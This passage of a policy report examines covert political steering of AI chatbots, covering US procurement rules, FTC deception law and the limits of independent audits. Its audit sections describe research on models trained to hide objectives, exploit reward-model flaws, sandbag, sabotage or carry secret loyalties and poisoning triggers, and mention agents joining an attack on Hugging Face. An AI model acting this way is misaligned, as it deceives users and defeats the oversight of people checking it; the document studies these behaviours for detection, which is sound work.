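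The contractor also judges what to report. In the final text, the duty covers a "material change that materially increases" bias, so a company can decide that the change or its effect was too small to report. A company that slanted a model on purpose would have to report its own misconduct, and few would. The duty still has some value, because hiding the change becomes a breach of contract as well as a scandal, and an employee who objects can point to a written rule.

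Advance notice of planned changes depends less on the vendor's honesty, since the vendor doesn't have to admit that anything is wrong. An agency that knows a new model is coming can put its own questions to the old model, save the answers and compare them with the new model's. It isn't clear that adding one sentence to a system prompt counts as materially changing a model, so the June terms might have missed this kind of change, which a company can make and undo in minutes.

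GSA's privacy rules make steering harder to target but also harder to prove. The June draft required "eyes off" handling, meaning that a vendor's staff couldn't read government prompts and answers. That makes it harder for them to slant answers for one particular office, though software could still slant answers on a particular subject. But the vendor's logs couldn't contain the prompts and answers either, so an agency that wants evidence of a slanted answer has to save its own copy. Civil-society groups including the digital-rights nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had warned that the March version could also stop vendors from noticing malfunctions (EFF, 2026).

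All of these terms apply only if a contract includes them, so they protect a House aide only if the House bought the chatbot under such a contract. They do not protect a voter with a free account.

### The Federal Trade Commission and deception

Consumer law covers more companies, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a company sells to the government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the commission to issue a policy statement on how that law applies to AI models. The statement was to explain when state laws that require developers to alter a model's truthful outputs force them to deceive people, and are therefore overridden by federal law. According to Antipov, the criteria in the commission's proposal on ideological bias are still in dispute.

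Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that advertised balanced answers while secretly slanting them. It would be harder to pursue a company that had made no such promise, although the FTC could argue that users expect a summary to be impartial.

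The focus on truthful outputs fits covert steering less well, because a selective summary of the AI Kill Switch Act may contain only true sentences. The FTC would then have to show that the omission itself misleads. It would also have to find out about the omission, and neither the order nor the deception test gives users a right to see a prompt or a record of changes.

### Who decides what counts as unbiased

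Trump's 2025 order begins its case for the rules with a real example. It cites the image generator that changed the race of historical figures, evidently Google's Gemini, as a model whose developer had put a social aim ahead of accuracy. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but shouldn't buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to an ideological agenda. Any customer may specify what it wants, and few people would object to a ministry asking for accurate answers.

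The customer here, however, is also a political actor with views on what is accurate. GSA's March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of dogma, which applied a supposedly neutral rule to one side of an argument. The agency dropped the example in June and removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from the final text. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcoming the changes. She called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" but noted that GSA could go only so far because the president's order still binds it.

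Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to those principles on request, and the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she favours testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject whatever they choose to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought the final version left less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts but still let an official try to coerce a vendor.

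That could happen without anyone issuing an order. Suppose an agency's benchmark marks a model down for mentioning climate damage when a user asks only what a pipeline would cost. The vendor sees its poor score and trains the next version to leave such things out. Staff then receive summaries without the climate costs, and neither they nor the public know why. Under the earlier definition, this would be covert steering by the developer, motivated by the government's benchmark.

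The effects could also spread beyond the government. Maintaining a separate federal model costs money, so a developer may prefer to train one model that passes the government's tests and sell it to everyone. A newspaper or an opposition politician would then get answers shaped by a standard the executive branch set.

Letting vendors assess themselves avoids this danger but brings back the original one, because a company with a stake in the decision would define bias and grade its own model. Government tests are at least independent of the vendor, and undisclosed questions are harder to train for. GSA could keep that advantage and still let outsiders check its standard by publishing each benchmark after retiring it.

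## What can an independent audit find?

An independent auditor who can only question a model will probably find a broad slant but miss a narrow one. Access to the weights and training data makes the auditor more likely to detect a slant, but proof that somebody intended it will almost always have to come from the company's records or staff. The best-known outside reviews with deeper access have concerned catastrophic risks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable audit for political slant.

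### Four levels of access

In a "black-box" audit, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which covers the weights and the model's internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers how the company built and deployed the model. Outside-the-box evidence includes training data, which shows what the model learned from, as well as change records and staff accounts, which can show who decided what and why.

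| Access | What the auditor can do | Steering it could expose | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Question the live product and compare its answers | A broad slant, a crude instruction or a sudden change, at any layer | A slant on a subject the auditor never raises; the reason for any slant |
| Weights | Run a private copy, study its internal activity, train it further | A slant or trigger in the model itself | System prompts, search, routing and filters |
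| Training data | Search the documents, examples and scores the model learned from | Doctored sources; examples that reward one side | Changes outside the model; sources the developer left out |
| Change records and staff | Read edit histories, approvals and instructions to raters; interview employees | Steering at any layer, including a prompt edit that somebody later reversed | Anything that nobody recorded or will admit |

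An auditor with a perfect copy of a model's weights can know less about the product than an ordinary subscriber, because the weights don't include the layers around the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because such access gives direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice.

That is true only if the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A company that knows which account belongs to the auditor could send the auditor's questions to a model without the covert steering, so the auditor should also use ordinary subscriptions that the company can't identify. The model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

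An auditor who has the weights also has a trusted reference copy of the model, which customers of closed models lack. The auditor could compare the live service with this copy, using the statistical tests for model substitution, to check whether the service is running the model under audit.

Training data is hard to search because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a model with 5 trillion parameters would learn from about 100 trillion tokens. The 250 documents that planted a trigger in much smaller models would come to roughly 287,000 tokens, or three in every billion. A random sample would almost certainly miss them. The auditor would have to search by subject, such as AI companies' legal liability. The auditor would also need the developer's rules for filtering data, since a developer can slant a model by removing documents.

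Records of how a model changed during training can narrow an auditor's search. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep signed records of every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), along with the data sources, settings and test results. An auditor could have successive checkpoints summarise the same bill and find the stage at which the summaries became unfavourable. The auditor would then naturally look for a motive in the instructions that staff wrote for that stage. A company could falsify the records, but every employee who remembers the change would then have to give the auditor the same false account.

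### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors in 2025 by hiding an objective in a model and asking four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the software that rates a model's answers during training, by exploiting its flaws. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed flaws. According to these documents, reward models gave high scores to answers that put chocolate in recipes, used needless decimal places or encouraged the user to vote. Further training taught the model to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

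A user would have seen only a collection of odd habits. To win, a team had to work out the objective behind them.

Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The teams' methods included questioning the model, studying its internal activity and searching the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. This makes sense, because a team that found the right documents could read about the flaws directly.

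The query-only team had to get the same information from a model trained to deflect questions about its aims. Chocolate in a recipe also looks more like a quirk than a clue. Auditors can sometimes get round such training by making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original study, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, the first method revealed something about the reward model's flaws in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At 1.2%, an auditor would need about 250 samples for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained it to hide its objective, both methods almost always failed.

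Audits with deep access would probably work less well against covert steering than they did in the game. The teams knew that the model had a hidden objective, while a real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. The training data also contained documents that practically revealed the objective. A developer that wanted to slant summaries of AI bills could reward the summaries it preferred, and the auditor would have to infer the slant from thousands of examples with no explanation.

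One game also can't show how often audits succeed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors can't repeat a blind game once they know the answer. In their game, auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, a task where random guessing would get two or three right on average. According to the researchers' summary, the auditors classified one model correctly using queries and simple probes of the models' internal activity, and two after they were allowed to train the models further.

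### Newer tests

Software agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours resemble covert steering by a developer: scepticism towards AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation, and subtle self-promotion when summarising information. An auditing agent, a small Claude model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any was right.

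With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for studying internal activity were less effective than that tool and often no better than chat.

The results for opposition to AI regulation varied more. In the group of models that was easiest to audit, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, because some of the concepts concerned AI governance and criticism of regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. A tool that describes internal activity in words raised it to 14, and two tools that generated varied prompts each raised it to 15.

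In the 2025 game, the team without access to the weights and data failed, but in *AuditBench* many varied prompts helped more than examining the model's internals. The best prompting tools still needed more than ordinary chat access. They controlled how an answer began or bypassed the chat format, and a commercial service does not have to allow either. In the hardest group of models to audit, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Allowing ten guesses was also generous, because an auditor who publicly accused a company of ten slants and was wrong about nine would not be believed about the other one.

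Anthropic tested its own auditing on stronger models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A human auditor then correctly identified all five models in less than two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

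The agent had recorded incriminating conversations for the other two, but the averages and the overall summary did not reflect them. The same could happen in a political audit if a model is slanted on one bill and even-handed on everything else, so somebody has to read the most suspicious answers one by one. The sabotage was also easier to find than covert steering would be, because the researchers had not trained the models to hide it, and the goal appeared in some models' reasoning.

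Success rates in such experiments depend partly on how researchers built the test models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours and found that some of the models had lost much of their ordinary ability to chat. One tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Detection rates may therefore be quite different for a commercial model that its developer has slanted skilfully.

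*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits examining only a model's outputs detected almost nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and not much even then. An auditor looking for steering by a developer can at least begin by checking whether the model favours that developer. The developer's lobbying records, government contracts and court cases show which decisions affect it and so which to test first.

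### How many questions a narrow slant takes

Suppose a slant appears in a share p of the answers to relevant prompts, such as all questions about AI policy. If an auditor picks n of these prompts at random, the chance that every one of them misses the slant is:

P(no hit) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be no more than 0.05, so the auditor needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

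For small values of p, this is about 3 divided by p.

| Share of relevant prompts that get a slanted answer | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An audit thus needs about 600 prompts to find a slant that appears in one answer out of 200. Cen and colleagues sent far more than that during the 2024 election, with over 12,000 prompts almost every day.

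Recognising a slanted answer is harder than eliciting one, because every sentence in a slanted summary may be true. If 0.5% of answers are slanted and reviewers recognise one in five of those, they detect slant in only 0.1% of answers, and the auditor needs about 3,000 prompts.

Reviewers will also suspect answers that nobody slanted. Among 600 answers, about three would be slanted. If reviewers caught all three but also flagged 2% of the rest, they would have 15 suspicious answers, 12 of them false alarms. The auditor could rerun each of the 15 prompts perhaps 20 times. If an answer was lopsided by chance, most of the repeats should be more balanced, but a steady slant would persist. The auditor would still have to distinguish deliberate steering from an unintended lean.

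The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the relevant ones, and an auditor who writes the prompts can easily break that assumption. If the slant concerns emergency shutdown powers and all 600 prompts are about privacy and copyright, 600 more on those topics won't help. More prompts also won't help if the company slants answers only for House of Representatives accounts and the auditor doesn't have one.

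A good guess about where a model is slanted helps an auditor far more than extra prompts do. An auditor who suspects that ChatGPT is slanted on the AI Kill Switch Act can ask for 50 summaries of that bill and 50 of a similar bill that regulates another industry. If the suspicion is right, nearly every prompt about the Act will trigger the slant, and the remaining difficulty is judging whether the two sets of summaries differ in fairness.

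### Payment, access and publication

An auditor can have a conflict of interest too. If a developer pays for the audit and can hire someone else next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Procurement lawyers would call this impaired objectivity. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, avoids this by refusing payment. METR (2026) took no fee for investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Free use creates a milder conflict than a fee, but the company can still withhold it, and few outside groups could afford to buy that much.

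Control over access and publication matters at least as much as money. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it.

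Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A review can therefore be critical even when the developer holds a veto. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

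METR also had to rely on the evidence Anthropic chose to include in its report. The report's claim closest to covert steering is that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That claim concerns catastrophic harm, and the report devotes no more than about a page to it. A reviewer who has only the report can judge the argument but can't search the training records for signs that someone deliberately misaligned the model.

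METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also sets criteria for independence, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic lists the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture helped build Britain's Redbox on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has some interest in those models' reputation, even if it owns no shares.

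Greater access did not let METR publish everything it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and report that the company had removed evidence. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

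The same arrangement would be awkward for an audit of political slant. Training data, instructions to raters and system prompts could all help a rival, so a company could remove the material that would show steering. The auditor could still say that the company had removed something important, so readers would know when they had to take the auditor's word. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no further redactions mattered to its conclusions unless the report noted otherwise.

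In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that a more basic obstacle is that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify or falsify. She also warns against relying on opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the point also applies to political slant. A claim that ChatGPT is fair is hard to audit. A company could instead make a claim that an auditor with access to its records could check, such as that between March and June it made no change to prompts, rewards or data filters that mentioned AI legislation, apart from those on an attached list.

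### An evaluator under Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch should not be the only evaluator of the models the government uses. Executive agencies have good reason to catch a model that favours its developer but not one that favours the executive, and they keep their evaluations classified.

The commentary cites the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies during the pandemic, to remove posts that officials considered misinformation, as a precedent for political pressure on AI companies. Two lower courts concluded that the pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court overturned their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

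The Foundation therefore wants Congress to give the job to GAO, the watchdog that already hears bid protests, or to a new body equally independent of the president. The auditor would have legal authority to test both government models and the commercial ones that most offices use. It would check that the models do not favour any official over the law, and it would report to Congress and publish its results where possible.

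The proposal would solve one conflict of interest but create another, because the majority party in Congress would control the evaluator's budget and has its own opinions about what a fair summary says. In 1995, Congress stopped funding its own expert body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. The Foundation warns that a government with enough access to verify a model also has a way to shape it, which would be just as true of a body that answered to Congress.

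Such a body would also have limited powers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress could not give the head of GAO the power to execute a law. GAO could probably inspect a model and publish a critical report, but could not order a developer to change it or an agency to stop using it. Publicity might be enough when the model is a commercial product with many other customers, but it would be less effective for a classified military system because GAO might not be able to publish its findings.

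The Foundation concedes that Congress moves slowly and suggests that independent researchers start testing commercial models now. Most would have only black-box access, but they could still detect crude slants and save dated answers for later comparison.

The commentary also predicts that some companies will welcome audits, because a company under pressure could truthfully tell officials that nobody can plant a hidden loyalty without detection. On present evidence, a company could truthfully say only that an audit would make detection more likely, though that might still discourage an official who fears a scandal.

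### Other proposals and legal duties

Banerjee and Aarne would rely on the executive branch. They recommend exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private specialists try to poison frontier models. They also want voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. This approach suits their main concern, foreign attackers, whom the intelligence agencies know the most about and have little reason to protect, but it would do little against a slant that the White House wanted.

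| Evaluator | Who pays | What access depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | Leadership may want the slant |
| An invited nonprofit such as METR | Donors, with free model use from the developer | An agreement with the developer | The developer can remove evidence from the published report |
| An executive agency | Taxpayers | Contracts and voluntary agreements | It may overlook a slant that suits the president |
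| A body under Congress | Taxpayers | A law that Congress has yet to pass | It may overlook a slant that suits the majority |
| Researchers with ordinary accounts | Grants or their own money | The product's terms of use | They see only outputs |

Two evaluators with different weaknesses would be better than one, because few slants would suit both the White House and an opposing majority in Congress. A slant that suits the AI industry as a whole is a bigger problem, because both parties receive money from the industry.

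According to Anthropic, American companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, a company can choose the auditor and the subject of the audit, so it can leave out political slant. GSA's right to run its own tests is firmer because it is part of a contract, but it covers only what the tests can measure from outside.

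Existing laws come close to requiring audits for covert steering, but don't quite do so. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks how they meet their duties under the act, which include assessing risks to elections and public debate. X is one of these platforms, but a chatbot is covered only if it is part of such a service or qualifies as one itself.

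The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power to look inside a model. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. The developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 helps companies comply and generally calls for outside evaluators. The risks it lists include harmful manipulation, including attempts to distort the beliefs of people who make high-stakes decisions. An evaluator could reasonably read that to cover a chatbot that misleads legislators' staff about a bill. But neither the act nor the code contains a specific instruction for evaluators to check whether a model favours the company that made it.
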